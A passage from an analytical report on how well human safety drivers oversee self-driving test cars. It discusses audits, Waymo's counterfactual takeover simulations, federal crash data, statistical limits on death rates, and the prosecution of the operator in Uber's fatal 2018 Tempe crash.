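A simple example shows why neither the failure rate nor the driver's skill is enough on its own. Suppose that one company's system fails once every 100 miles and its drivers catch 99.9% of the failures. Another company's system fails only once every 10,000 miles, but its drivers catch 90%. Dividing the distance between failures by the share that the drivers miss gives the distance between unhandled failures:

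first company: 100 miles ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 miles

second company: 10,000 miles ÷ 0.10 = 100,000 miles

The second company's software is a hundred times more reliable, but its testing exposes the public to the same number of unhandled failures per mile. If its drivers caught 80% of failures instead of 90%, there would be an unhandled failure every 50,000 miles, and its testing would be twice as dangerous as the first company's. These figures are invented, and an unhandled failure does not always cause a crash, because often nobody is in the way.

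The first company depends far more on its drivers than the second does. If a regulator assumed that safety drivers miss at least one failure in ten, as British guidance does for process-plant operators, the second company could still claim one unhandled failure per 100,000 miles, but the first could claim no better than one per 1,000 miles. The first company's drivers may catch 99.9% of failures, since frequent failures keep people alert, but the company would need strong evidence to rely on that figure.

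How much evidence? If an event has not occurred in a large number of independent trials, statisticians can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about three divided by the number of trials. To show that its drivers miss no more than 0.1% of failures, the first company would need them to catch about 3,000 in a row. The second would need about 30 in a row to show a miss rate of no more than 10%. Either way, this takes about 300,000 miles of driving without a miss:

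first company: 3,000 failures × 100 miles = 300,000 miles

second company: 30 failures × 10,000 miles = 300,000 miles

A large test fleet can cover that distance, but the result would describe only the average driver. If each company divided the miles equally among 100 drivers, each driver at the first company would face about 30 failures, enough to identify someone who was doing badly. At the second company, the drivers would face 30 failures in total, so most would face none, and the company would know almost nothing about most of them even if the fleet had a perfect record.

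Both companies would also have to search their logs for missed failures that ended harmlessly, since only a few missed failures would lead to crashes. The second company would also need to stage failures on a closed course to learn about individual drivers. AVSC's fault-injection training would suit this purpose if companies recorded the results and repeated the exercise throughout a driver's career. Drivers would probably do better in these exercises than on an ordinary shift because they would expect something to go wrong.

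AVSC recognises part of Koopman and Osyk's argument. It tells companies to consider the system's maturity when they set breaks and working hours, and says driver monitoring may become more important as failures become rarer. But it does not ask companies to estimate how often the system fails and how often drivers miss a failure, or to combine the two estimates.

*Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, a British specification from BSI for companies that prepare safety cases, requires safety drivers to be able to intervene when needed, including in emergencies, so that a company can rely on them "as a safety mitigation". The company's safety case must therefore include evidence that its drivers are effective.

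### What an audit can establish

In December 2021 Argo AI, a developer backed by Ford and Volkswagen, announced that it had passed an audit of its safety driver programme. TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had compared Argo's procedures with AVSC's guideline and J3018. It concluded that the procedures met, and in some cases exceeded, industry best practices and standards.

According to Argo AI (2021), auditors from TÜV SÜD examined how the company hired drivers and trained them in a four-week course, which included fault injection on a test track. They also looked at daily briefings, the 15-minute break every two hours, and the process for reporting problems to engineers. They noted that a dashboard camera tracked the driver's gaze and gave alerts. Argo tested applicants for ten types of drug instead of AVSC's five, and required drivers to recertify every year in a programme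 lasting several days.

This is good evidence that Argo had a well-organised programme. But the audit covered how Argo selected, trained and oversaw its drivers, not how reliable its software was, so it could not show whether those measures suited the software's reliability. Argo also gives no results for its drivers, such as how quickly they took over, how many injected faults they missed, or how often the camera caught them looking away, and drivers at a company that followed every procedure Argo describes could still miss one failure in five.

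Argo asked for the audit, which no US law required. TÜV SÜD's independence gives its findings more weight than a company's own assurance, but the public mostly learns of voluntary audits from companies that have passed. A developer that did badly could fix the problems or abandon the audit without telling anyone.

The self-driving truck company TuSimple announced a similar audit in April 2023. TÜV SÜD compared its policies, processes and procedures for safety drivers with the same two documents and found no failures to conform, according to Fleet News Daily's *Leading Independent Auditor “Greenlights” TuSimple Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Safety Processes* (2023). Aurora, another developer of self-driving trucks, says only that its operator training includes key parts of the AVSC and SAE guidance, such as initial training and periodic evaluations, in *Out on the Road*.

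Waymo (2025) has also had TÜV SÜD audit its work, but these audits covered its safety case programme and the staff who advise driverless cars remotely. Waymo says the auditors interviewed employees to check that the company applied its safety case policies, and spent several days watching remote assistance. The same methods would be useful for a safety driver programme, because an auditor who only read Uber's written rules in early 2018 would have missed how rarely its supervisors checked the video.

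In April 2023, Philip Koopman, who teaches at Carnegie Mellon University, suggested that the industry could publicly pledge to follow its own safety standards, including J3018 (SAE Update, 2023). A year later, in *SAE J3018 for operational safety*, he called J3018 an excellent starting point and said testers should do at least what it recommends (Koopman, 2024). But he found it "a bit light" on measuring whether safety drivers reduce risk, and thought it implicitly assumed that training would make testing acceptably safe. He also wants the takeover controls to meet ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for vehicle electronics, because even an alert driver needs the car to respond.

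SAE has since moved towards testing individual drivers. Its J3300/3, *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification* (2026), issued in July 2026, sets out how a safety driver can earn a certificate from an SAE-certified examiner. An independent administrator keeps the records. The certificate is part of a series of driving qualifications. When the series was new, AutoConnectedCar's *Pro Driver Standards from SAE* (2020) reported that it had objective pass/fail criteria. The certificate gives employers an outside judgement of whether a particular person has the necessary skills, which an audit of company procedures cannot provide. However, the exam measures those skills while the driver is trying to pass it, and most of the danger comes hours into an uneventful shift.

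## What takeovers and crashes with a safety driver on board have shown since 2018

Ordinary shifts produce evidence that an exam cannot. When a safety driver takes over, the car records what the driver did and what the automated system was doing just before. The developer can then work out whether the car would have hit something if the driver had not taken over. Waymo has published the most detailed attempt to do this.

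### Replaying takeovers in simulation

*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports every contact between a Waymo car and anything else during 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix, Arizona. Of these miles, 65,000 were driverless, and safety drivers supervised the rest during 2019. The contacts include very light ones, such as a pedestrian walking into the side of a stopped car.

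The researchers also looked for contacts that takeovers had prevented. They used counterfactual simulation, which replays an event with one thing changed, in this case the driver's decision to intervene. It works in four steps:

1. The simulation starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration at the takeover. It runs the software version that the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data, and calculates where the car would have gone.
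2. It compares this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If the paths never overlap, there is no contact.
3. If they do overlap, the recorded paths may be misleading, because other people were reacting to what the safety driver did. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian who is not going to cross, and the driver takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind has no reason to brake, so a replay in which the Waymo car keeps slowing would show a false collision. A model of human behaviour therefore replaces that driver's recorded path with a realistic delay followed by braking or swerving.
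4. If the contact remains, analysts estimate the risk of injury from the speeds, the angle and the object hit.

For more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed that no contact would have occurred if the driver had not intervened. It showed contact in the other 29 cases. On the road, the driver avoided the contact in 27 of these and made it milder in the other two.

| | No injury expected | Some risk of injury, no airbag | Airbag deployment | Total |
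|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts that happened | 14 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Contacts in simulation | 16 | 8 | 5 | 29 |

One of the 18 involved a driverless car. If the simulations are right, safety drivers' takeovers reduced their cars' contacts from 46 to 19, or by 59%. They also prevented or softened five of the seven contacts serious enough to set off an airbag.

Most of the danger came from other people's driving. In one simulated crash, the Waymo car stopped in its lane at night and a wrong-way driver hit it at 29 mph. In another, a tractor-trailer ran a stop sign. Four times, another driver tried to pass on the right while the Waymo car was turning right, and the safety driver took over. None of the 47 contacts involved a Waymo car striking a pedestrian or cyclist. The study is therefore good evidence that safety drivers can prevent crashes when a fairly mature system encounters reckless drivers.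 It provides little evidence about the kind of failure that killed Elaine Herzberg, in which the system misjudged a person crossing the road.

### How far to trust the result

The simulations could overcount or undercount crashes. Another driver might have swerved in time to prevent a simulated crash, or might have been distracted and caused one that did not occur in the simulation. Waymo's behaviour models are proprietary and produce a single response to each situation, although real people's responses vary. The simulations also stop at the first impact, so they leave out any later collision.

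Waymo controlled the data, the models and the choice of city and year. It published counts, descriptions and some diagrams, which are not enough for an outsider to rerun the analysis. But its commercial interest probably did not lead it to exaggerate what the drivers achieved. The company was expanding its driverless service, and every simulated contact was a crash that its software would have had without a safety driver. A bias in Waymo's favour would have produced fewer simulated contacts and made the drivers look less useful.

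The simulations begin with takeovers, so they can reveal cases in which the person did better than the software, but not cases in which the software avoided something a person would have hit. The 29 contacts therefore don't establish that the software was "not as good as the safety drivers", the conclusion that a commentator who had once taken Waymo's safety driver training draws from them in *New Waymo data shows superhuman safety*.

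The study comes closer than any other public source to measuring the share of failures that drivers miss. Any contact that resulted from a missed failure would be among the 18 that actually happened. In all 18, another road user ran into the Waymo car, and in 14 the other vehicle hit it from behind. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little to prevent a rear-end collision.

Suppose, generously, that none of these contacts was avoidable. Waymo's drivers then responded in all 29 cases where a takeover mattered. By the rule of three, the calculation used earlier for an unbroken run of caught failures, the upper limit on the miss rate is:

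3 ÷ 29 ≈ 10%

If the two softened contacts count as failures, because the takeover came too late or was not enough, the observed failure rate is 7% and the upper limit is about 20%. The true rate may be far lower, but 6.1 million miles of testing by a well-resourced company cannot rule out a failure rate of one in ten, which is what British guidance assumes for process-plant operators.

The evidence is thin because drivers rarely have to take over when a collision is seconds away. Waymo's drivers did so once every 210,000 miles, so a driver who supervised 25,000 miles a year would do so about once every eight years. Takeovers of any kind were much more common. If those 29 urgent takeovers were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 29,000 in all, or at least one every 210 miles. Many were presumably routine, since Schwall and colleagues count every switch out of automated mode.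 Waymo's drivers therefore had plenty of practice at taking control, but almost none at doing it to avoid an imminent collision.

Google had done a similar exercise several years earlier. According to Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, its drivers initiated 69 takeovers for safety reasons in California between September 2014 and November 2015. In Google's simulations, 13 of these cases would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. Google's cars drove 424,331 automated miles in that period, which works out to about one prevented collision per 33,000 miles. The sixfold improvement by 2019 is only a rough guide to progress, because the company had changed its cars, methods and roads.

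The share of takeovers that prevent a crash depends heavily on which takeovers a researcher includes. It was 19% for Google's safety-related takeovers and less than 0.1% for all of Waymo's takeovers in Phoenix. A study by Song and colleagues put it at 68%, probably because they were examining the events that lead up to crashes. Readers can learn very little about a developer's drivers from such a percentage unless they know which takeovers were counted.

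### What takeover times leave out

Dixit and colleagues also collected takeover times from the same California filings. Google and Mercedes-Benz gave precise figures, while the other companies that reported times gave only upper limits, such as "less than one second".

| Company | System failures with a recorded time | Mean time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 165 | 0.83 seconds | 0.53 seconds |
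| Mercedes-Benz | 487 | 0.84 seconds | 0.90 seconds |

The average response times are very short and almost identical at the two companies, although their cars are very different. But the averages don't show the slowest takeovers, which are the most likely to end in a crash. At Mercedes-Benz, the standard deviation is larger than the mean. Since times cannot be negative, this implies that some drivers took several times longer than average.

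California defined takeover time as the time from the alert until the driver took manual control. It therefore covers only problems the system detected itself, and excludes the time a driver needs to notice an error without an alert.

The Tempe crash shows how misleading takeover times can be. Uber's car sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the driver steered 0.02 seconds before impact. Her takeover time, measured from the alert, was 0.18 seconds. That is far shorter than the average at Google or Mercedes-Benz, so by this measure alone her response in a fatal crash would count as excellent. She had looked up about a second before impact and was already reacting when the alert sounded.

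Logs also leave out failures that nobody noticed. Suppose a system makes 100 dangerous errors. Drivers respond to 90 of them in an average of 0.83 seconds and never notice the other ten, which end harmlessly because the road is empty. The logged average would be 0.83 seconds, and it would be the same if drivers missed 50 errors and responded to the rest just as quickly.

Dixit and colleagues found that takeover times rose as each company accumulated miles, and they attributed this to drivers' growing trust in the system. The rise fits laboratory research on complacency, but the correlations were only 0.12 for Mercedes-Benz and 0.16 for Google, so accumulated miles accounted for less than 3% of the variation in takeover times. The researchers also used each company's total mileage, not each driver's experience. On this evidence, complacency hardly slowed drivers' responses to alarms. It may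 have done more harm to their ability to notice errors when no alarm sounded, which the filings did not measure.

### Crashes in which the driver was the weak point

In June 2018, a Waymo safety driver fell asleep on a freeway and touched the accelerator, which turned off the automated system, and the minivan hit the median. Quartz, citing The Information, reported that the impact woke him and that he turned round and drove back to the office. At a company meeting about the crash, an employee asked whether safety drivers spent too long on the road and was told that they could take a break whenever they needed one, which relies on drivers to recognise their own tiredness.

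The automated system had apparently been driving adequately until the safety driver switched it off. The car would probably have been safer at that moment if pressing the accelerator had not turned the system off, although a driver who is awake needs a quick way to take control. Better driver selection or training would not solve this design problem.

In October 2018, a Waymo minivan injured a motorcyclist after its safety driver took control. According to Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*, which draws on the company's report to the state, the minivan was travelling at 21 mph in the middle of three lanes on El Camino Real in Mountain View when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The safety driver took over and steered into the right-hand lane, which a motorcyclist had just entered from behind to overtake, and the minivan's rear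 bumper struck the motorcycle.

In *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), Waymo's chief executive wrote that the system had been tracking both the car and the motorcycle, and that in simulation it slowed down and shifted slightly within its lane, avoiding both. This account deserves some suspicion because Waymo was simulating its own product and published the result while explaining an injury. But it is plausible, because the sensors cover both sides at once, while a person looking at a car on the left cannot also check the lane on the right.

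The driver was watching the road, saw a hazard and responded quickly, which is much of what training and attention cameras are meant to achieve. Koopman and Osyk's conditions for a safety case also require the supervisor to manage the failure adequately, but here there may have been no failure to manage. Any estimate of how much safety drivers help therefore has to subtract the crashes they cause. A developer could reduce these crashes by teaching drivers to brake before they swerve, and by putting traffic in the next lane when staging failures on a closed course.

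### Federal crash reports with and without a safety driver

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required developers to report crashes under a standing general order. The order covers prototypes, and NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts a system as an ADS "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". A crash is reportable if the ADS was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if a safety driver took over just before impact.

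The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives developers five days to report a crash that involves a death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, a towed vehicle, or a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian or cyclist. They report less serious crashes monthly, and generally only if the property damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Counts from before and after the amendment are therefore not directly comparable.

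Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, presented NHTSA's analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, nearly all from before the change. Cars and other light vehicles account for 1,437 of them. The following figures for light vehicles include two common types of crash:

| | No safety driver | Safety driver, ADS on at impact | Safety driver had taken over |
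|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,033 | 272 | About 90 |
| Test vehicle stopped at impact | 63% | 58% | 23% |
| Rear-end crashes in which the test vehicle hit the other | 6 of 262 | 0 of 156 | 6 of 21 |
| Sideswipes in which the test vehicle hit the other | 8 of 242 | 1 of 30 | 8 of 24 |

Wiacek lists about 40 more crashes with a safety driver only as "ADS not engaged". The crash involving Waymo's sleeping driver would presumably have belonged in this category.

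In crashes with a safety driver on board and the ADS on, the test vehicle was almost never the striking vehicle. After a takeover, it was the striking vehicle in 14 of 45 rear-end crashes and sideswipes. This difference doesn't show that safety drivers are worse drivers than the software, because drivers take over when something is already going wrong, so these crashes come from the hardest situations. A late takeover also means that a crash the software began is counted under "taken over" instead of "ADS on", which makes the software look better and the driver worse. Some of the 14 may also resemble the motorcycle collision, in which the takeover itself caused the harm. To separate these explanations, NHTSA would need a simulation of each crash without the takeover.

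In some cases a takeover did not prevent a crash. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, quotes a report in which a test car stopped in a parking lot for a vehicle backing up. The operator took over and reversed, but the other vehicle kept coming and hit the car.

Vehicles without a safety driver were involved in 5% of the light-vehicle crashes in the second half of 2021 and 89% in the first half of 2025. Over the same period, companies moved from testing to running driverless taxi services. The rise therefore mostly reflects a larger share of miles driven without a safety driver, and is not evidence that removing the driver made the cars more dangerous.

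The kind of work a car is doing also affects its crashes. In 24% of the sideswipes in which another vehicle struck a driverless car, the car was picking up a passenger. In some of NHTSA's crash narratives, a rider opened a door into passing traffic. None of the comparable sideswipes with a safety driver happened during a pick-up. A test car that carries no passengers avoids this risk regardless of its safety driver's skill.

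A fair comparison of crashes with and without a safety driver would need the miles driven in each case, on similar roads and with similar software. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that companies do not have to submit their mileage or fleet size, and that it has not adjusted the crash counts for either. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, makes the same complaint in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, noting that Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage but other companies do not. Espeland's slides state that NHTSA makes no safety claims from the data.

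### San Francisco, where researchers had the mileage

California collects mileage data from companies that test with a safety driver. Chen and Shladover (2024) used this data in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* to calculate crash rates in San Francisco. They combined state and federal records and excluded freeways.

| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
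|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's ordinary drivers, 2020 | 139.0 million | 2,158 | 15.5 |
| Automated cars with a safety driver, December 2019 to November 2022 | 9.2 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo driverless, to August 2023 | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise driverless, to August 2023 | 0.73 million | 44 | About 60 |

Driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former self-driving company, crashed almost four times as often as the supervised cars, while Waymo's crashed about as often as the supervised cars. These comparisons do not reliably show whether safety drivers had been preventing most crashes, as Cruise's result suggests, or made little difference, as Waymo's suggests. The supervised miles came from Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox together, at different times and with software of varying quality. Waymo's 14 crashes are also compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 8 to 24 crashes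 per million miles.

The biggest problem with comparing supervised and driverless cars is that companies remove the safety driver when they think the software is ready, so the supervised fleet contains the weaker systems. If both groups crash equally often, crash rates alone cannot show whether the drivers are making up for much worse software or adding nothing to software that is just as good.

Chen and Shladover point out that when a driver takes over and prevents a crash, no crash report exists. Waymo's simulations count those events. A regulator that had both crash reports and simulation results for the same fleet could estimate how often the software needed help and how often the driver failed to give it.

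In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, or 18%, the ADS had disengaged just before impact. A takeover could hardly have helped in most of the others, because the test car was standing still in half of all the crashes. The similarity to Uber's ordinary drivers is mildly reassuring about the public's overall exposure to these tests. But ride-hailing drivers may not report minor crashes, and the automated cars had the advantage of two potential drivers, a human and a machine.

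### Miles driven and people killed

Crashes are common enough to count, but Tempe became notorious because someone died. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stationary vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another vehicle. NBC Bay Area's *Multiple-vehicle crash in SF marks first time driverless car involved* called it the first fatal US crash involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat, and named only the Tempe crash as an earlier death involving a self-driving car. This is a news report rather than a search of every test programme, so it does not rule out other deaths in tests with a safety driver, particularly outside the United States.

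In October 2026, a Tesla struck and killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80 in Vallejo, California. The driver told police that the car had been in its "full self-driving" mode, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026). Preliminary video showed the car braking and swerving at about 70 mph. The death is relevant to how well people supervise automation, but it should not be counted among crashes with professional safety drivers, because the product is driver assistance supervised by the customer.

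No federal agency publishes a total for miles driven with a safety driver. Waymo had driven over 10 million miles by November 2018 and over 20 million by late 2020, most of them with an operator. It therefore drove roughly 10 million miles in those two years. The San Francisco figures add up to 9.2 million, but some of Waymo's miles appear in both totals, so the documented distance since late 2018 is between 10 and 19 million miles. The real total must be higher, because these sources omit most other companies' testing outside San Francisco and everything after 2022.

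For the sake of argument, assume 20 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 20 million = 15 deaths per 100 million miles

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US figure for 2022 of 1.34 per 100 million miles. It labels this an accident rate, but it can only be a death rate, since the same paper reports about 2.1 crashes per million miles. A clean record over different distances would establish the following:

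| Miles without a death | Upper limit, deaths per 100 million miles | Multiple of the US average |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 30 | 22 |
| 20 million | 15 | 11 |
| 50 million | 6 | 4.5 |
| 100 million | 3 | 2.2 |
| 224 million | 1.34 | 1 |

Twenty million miles without a death is thus compatible with testing being eleven times as deadly as ordinary driving, or much safer. The benchmark is harder to meet in California, where Dixit and colleagues give one death per 108 million miles. A test fleet would need to drive about 324 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate. Both comparisons somewhat favor the test fleets, because the averages for ordinary driving include old cars, drunk drivers and rural roads.

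Starting the count just after Tempe also favours the developers, because it excludes the death that prompted the question. With one death in 20 million miles instead of none, the upper limit rises from 15 to about 24 deaths per 100 million miles.

A death rate is an even weaker measure of the safety driver alone. In Phoenix, Waymo's software needed rescuing from a contact about once every 210,000 miles, which would mean about 95 times in 20 million miles. Suppose that one in 200 of those contacts would have killed somebody, an invented figure but not an absurd one, given that Waymo expected no severe injuries from any of its 29. If no driver had ever intervened, the expected number of deaths would have been:

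95 ÷ 200 ≈ 0.48

Even if every safety driver had been asleep, a fleet with software as good as Waymo's was in 2019, driving on similar roads, would then have had about a 62% chance of completing 20 million miles without any deaths.

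## The prosecution of the Tempe operator, 2019 to 2023

Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's family on 28 March 2018, ten days after the crash, according to *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, a court filing by Kratter and Morrison, lawyers for the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. They suspect that Uber wanted to avoid handing over documents in a lawsuit. The settlement kept the family's claim out of court. The criminal case took more than five years, and Vasquez was the only person convicted.

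### The decision not to charge Uber

Tempe is in Maricopa County, whose prosecutors had taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. They passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In a short letter dated 4 March 2019, Yavapai County Attorney Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019).

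Her decision ended her office's review of Uber and removed the conflict, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County. For the investigation of Vasquez, her letter recommended an expert analysis of the collision video, which her office thought probably did not show events accurately. The expert would work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, and when.

Polk wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, which included findings on Uber's one-person crews, unwatched cabin video and lack of a safety division. She may have known much of this from the police file. Without knowing her reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether she thought Uber had done nothing criminal or doubted that prosecutors could prove a case against a corporation, so the letter is poor evidence that Uber ran its tests with reasonable care.

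### The case against Vasquez

A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 27 August 2020, according to an Associated Press report carried by CKOM. She pleaded not guilty on 15 September, and the court released her with an ankle monitor (*Maricopa County Grand Jury Indicts Backup Driver In Fatal Self-Driving Uber Crash*, Arizona Daily Independent, 2020). A conviction would have carried at least a year in prison, KTNV reported.

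Negligent homicide in Arizona requires criminal negligence, a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. The prosecution argued that Vasquez had been watching *The Voice*, a television singing contest, on her phone. Uber banned phone use, a video service's records showed the programme streaming, and the cabin camera had filmed her looking down.

*Demand For Dismissal* (Kratter and Morrison, 2022), a letter to the county attorney, describes a Tempe detective's grand jury testimony. The detective said the operator had looked towards her right knee, where he believed her phone was, at least 166 times, and had sometimes smiled or laughed. He also testified that she could easily have avoided the collision if she had not been watching television.

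"Easily" goes further than the NTSB, which thought an attentive driver would likely have avoided the crash or made it less severe. It also contradicts the first police account, given days after the crash, when Tempe's police chief watched the videos and said the collision would have been difficult for a human or a computer to avoid. The dashboard video had probably misled her, because it made the road look darker than it was.

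### Two phones

Vasquez had two phones with her, and her lawyers argued that the detective had mixed them up:

| | Work phone | Personal phone |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of case | Black | Gold |
| Position during the drive, according to the defence | Near her right knee | On the front passenger seat |
| Video app found by police | YouTube | Hulu, which was streaming *The Voice* |

According to Kratter and Morrison, Vasquez was only listening to the programme through the car's audio system, which Uber allowed. She was looking at the work phone because Uber required its drivers to follow messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and reprimanded those who did not answer promptly.

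The cabin video supports part of this account. The lawyers say it shows her placing the black phone by her knee at the start of the shift. After the crash, she reaches towards the passenger seat, picks up the gold phone and makes a call. Phone records confirm which phone she used.

If the description is accurate, it is strong evidence that she was not watching *The Voice* on the phone by her knee, but much weaker evidence that she was reading work messages. Slack was installed on both phones, and the lawyers believe the software police used to copy the phones could not detect Slack messages. The work-messages explanation also differs from her statement to the NTSB that she had been using the car's tablet. Uber's message history might have helped settle the question, because investigators could have compared the times of the messages with the times she looked down.

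The dispute also affects the NTSB's finding of probable cause, which identifies Vasquez's personal phone as the distraction. Her lawyers say the board relied on the detective's findings. Even by their account, Vasquez spent much of the trip looking away from the road. But if their account is right, Uber banned phones while requiring its drivers to read one, and starting a programme before setting off would look less reckless if Vasquez only meant to listen to it.

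The prosecutors replied that Vasquez could present this account at trial and that they did not have to give a grand jury every alternative theory. Arizona does require them to present "clearly exculpatory" evidence, which is evidence strong enough to deter a grand jury from finding probable cause. The phone evidence undermined the claim that she was watching television, but her 166 looks away from the road might have been enough for an indictment whatever she was looking at. Her lawyers demanded on 13 June 2022 that the county attorney dismiss the case, but the county attorney did not.

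### The standard for a safety driver

The defence motion also objected that the grand jury had not heard about Uber's part in the crash. Jurors did not learn that Uber had removed the second operator and switched off Volvo's emergency braking. They also did not hear about automation complacency, a term that appears 18 times in the NTSB report.

They also did not hear about a 48-minute recorded phone call in which an Uber technical programme manager told a detective that the company had no safety culture. He said he had documents to support this and named an expert on complacency. According to the motion, the detective pursued neither. The lawyers were arguing for their client, but the NTSB independently confirmed the main facts about the missing safeguards.

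Vasquez's lawyers argued chiefly that the grand jury should have compared her with another person monitoring an automated car, but had compared her with the driver of an ordinary one. They also argued that her distraction could not be a gross deviation from reasonable care, because the NTSB had called prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The first part of the argument is persuasive because the jobs are different. Visual Expert, the website of Marc Green, who criticised the NTSB's probable cause finding, likewise faults the Tempe police for ignoring evidence that people supervise automated cars worse than they drive ordinary ones. The second part is weaker because typical behaviour can still be unreasonable. Many motorists speed, for example, and courts still convict them. A court might expect more of a professional monitor than of an ordinary driver, because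 the monitor is employed specifically to watch the road.

*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post on the Arizona State Law Journal's website, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. Probably no one could, but Vasquez had so little time to respond partly because she was looking down.

Uber's cameras filmed every safety driver, and a random sample of the video would have shown how often they looked down. If many of them did so for a third of their driving time, as Vasquez did, it would be harder to call her conduct a gross deviation, and Uber's supervision would look worse. If she was an extreme case, the charge would be stronger. Uber's own spot-checks were too few and too selective to show how common her behavior was.

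### The guilty plea

Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023, before the case reached trial, and Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. The offence was an undesignated felony, which the court could reclassify as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

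At the hearing, prosecutor Tiffany Brady said Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Morrison told the judge that once Uber put Vasquez in the car without a second employee, a crash was only a matter of time.

Arizona law defines endangerment as recklessly exposing another person to a substantial risk of imminent death or physical injury. Because the offence is creating the risk, prosecutors no longer had to prove that an attentive driver would have saved Herzberg. The plea left the dispute over the phones unresolved, and no jury decided how much care the law requires of a safety driver. The case shows other prosecutors that an endangerment charge may lead to a conviction, but it doesn't show how a contested trial would end.

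### How well "moral crumple zone" fits

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. Blaming that person protects the technology's reputation. Elish first posted a version of the paper in April 2016, before the Tempe crash.

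Elish's main examples are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. At Three Mile Island, a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and other readings misled the operators into shutting off the emergency pumps. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their careers monitoring automation. They pulled the nose up when they should have lowered it, and all 228 people on board died. In both cases, she says, early news coverage focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the design and management that had made them likely.

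Elish expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, highly publicised accidents. Her contrasting case is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The public blamed the machine rather than its operators, who could not see that it had malfunctioned. The accidents became public only after investigators had spent months studying the causes.

Elish describes how television channels repeatedly showed the video of Vasquez looking down, and how the police chief suggested within days of the crash that Uber was probably not at fault but that the driver might face charges. After police released the streaming records in June 2018, news coverage portrayed Vasquez as having been watching television. Her lawyers' letter lists 14 articles that reported this.

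Vasquez had no control over the software, the one-second delay before emergency braking, the disabled Volvo system or the size of the crew. In this she resembles Elish's operators, but she did control where she looked. The operators at Three Mile Island and on Flight 447 were trying to manage an emergency with confusing information, whereas Vasquez missed one that she would probably have seen through the windscreen if she had been watching the road. Even if she looked down to read Uber's messages, she could have waited for a red light. She therefore deserves blame for not watching the road, but she was not solely responsible for the crash.

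The technology was also blamed. The NTSB described the failures of Uber's software in detail, and Arizona's governor barred the company from further testing in the state. Elish's concept fits the first weeks of publicity and the outcome of the criminal case better than the full public record. Elish says that her paper concerns perceptions of blame and not legal liability, so it cannot show that the charge was legally wrong.

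The term would better fit a driver who watched the road throughout, followed Uber's instruction not to intervene until a collision was imminent, braked half a second too late, and was then charged by prosecutors who had cleared Uber. She would have broken no rule, and the same design decisions would have left her too little time to avoid the crash.

### Monitoring records as evidence

The cabin camera was there partly to prevent inattention, but no supervisor is known to have watched Vasquez's footage before the crash and used it to correct her. Afterwards, a detective reviewed the footage and counted 166 glances. A training record or signed phone policy also helps prove fault in court, because it shows that the driver knew the rule. All these records can be used to prove an employee's fault even if no one looked at them before the crash, though they can prevent a crash only if someone uses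 them beforehand.

Such records can also help the driver. Vasquez's lawyers used the same video to identify the phones, and used an Uber document to show that the company allowed audio. But a driver depends on others to preserve the records and hand them over. Uber held the video and the company rules, and it had its own liability to consider.

The records were also far more detailed about Vasquez than about her managers. Uber filmed her for the whole trip but logged only the video reviews that found a violation, so nobody could count the times a manager failed to review the video. A developer could correct this by logging every review, including who watched, which minutes they watched and what they did next.

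Such a log would create a legal risk for the developer. If a supervisor sees a driver using a phone and lets her continue, the log proves that the company knew. A company that rarely checks on its drivers can plead ignorance, and Uber was not criminally charged for failing to check. SAE's 2020 guideline does not cover the retention of performance data, partly because of legal concerns like these.

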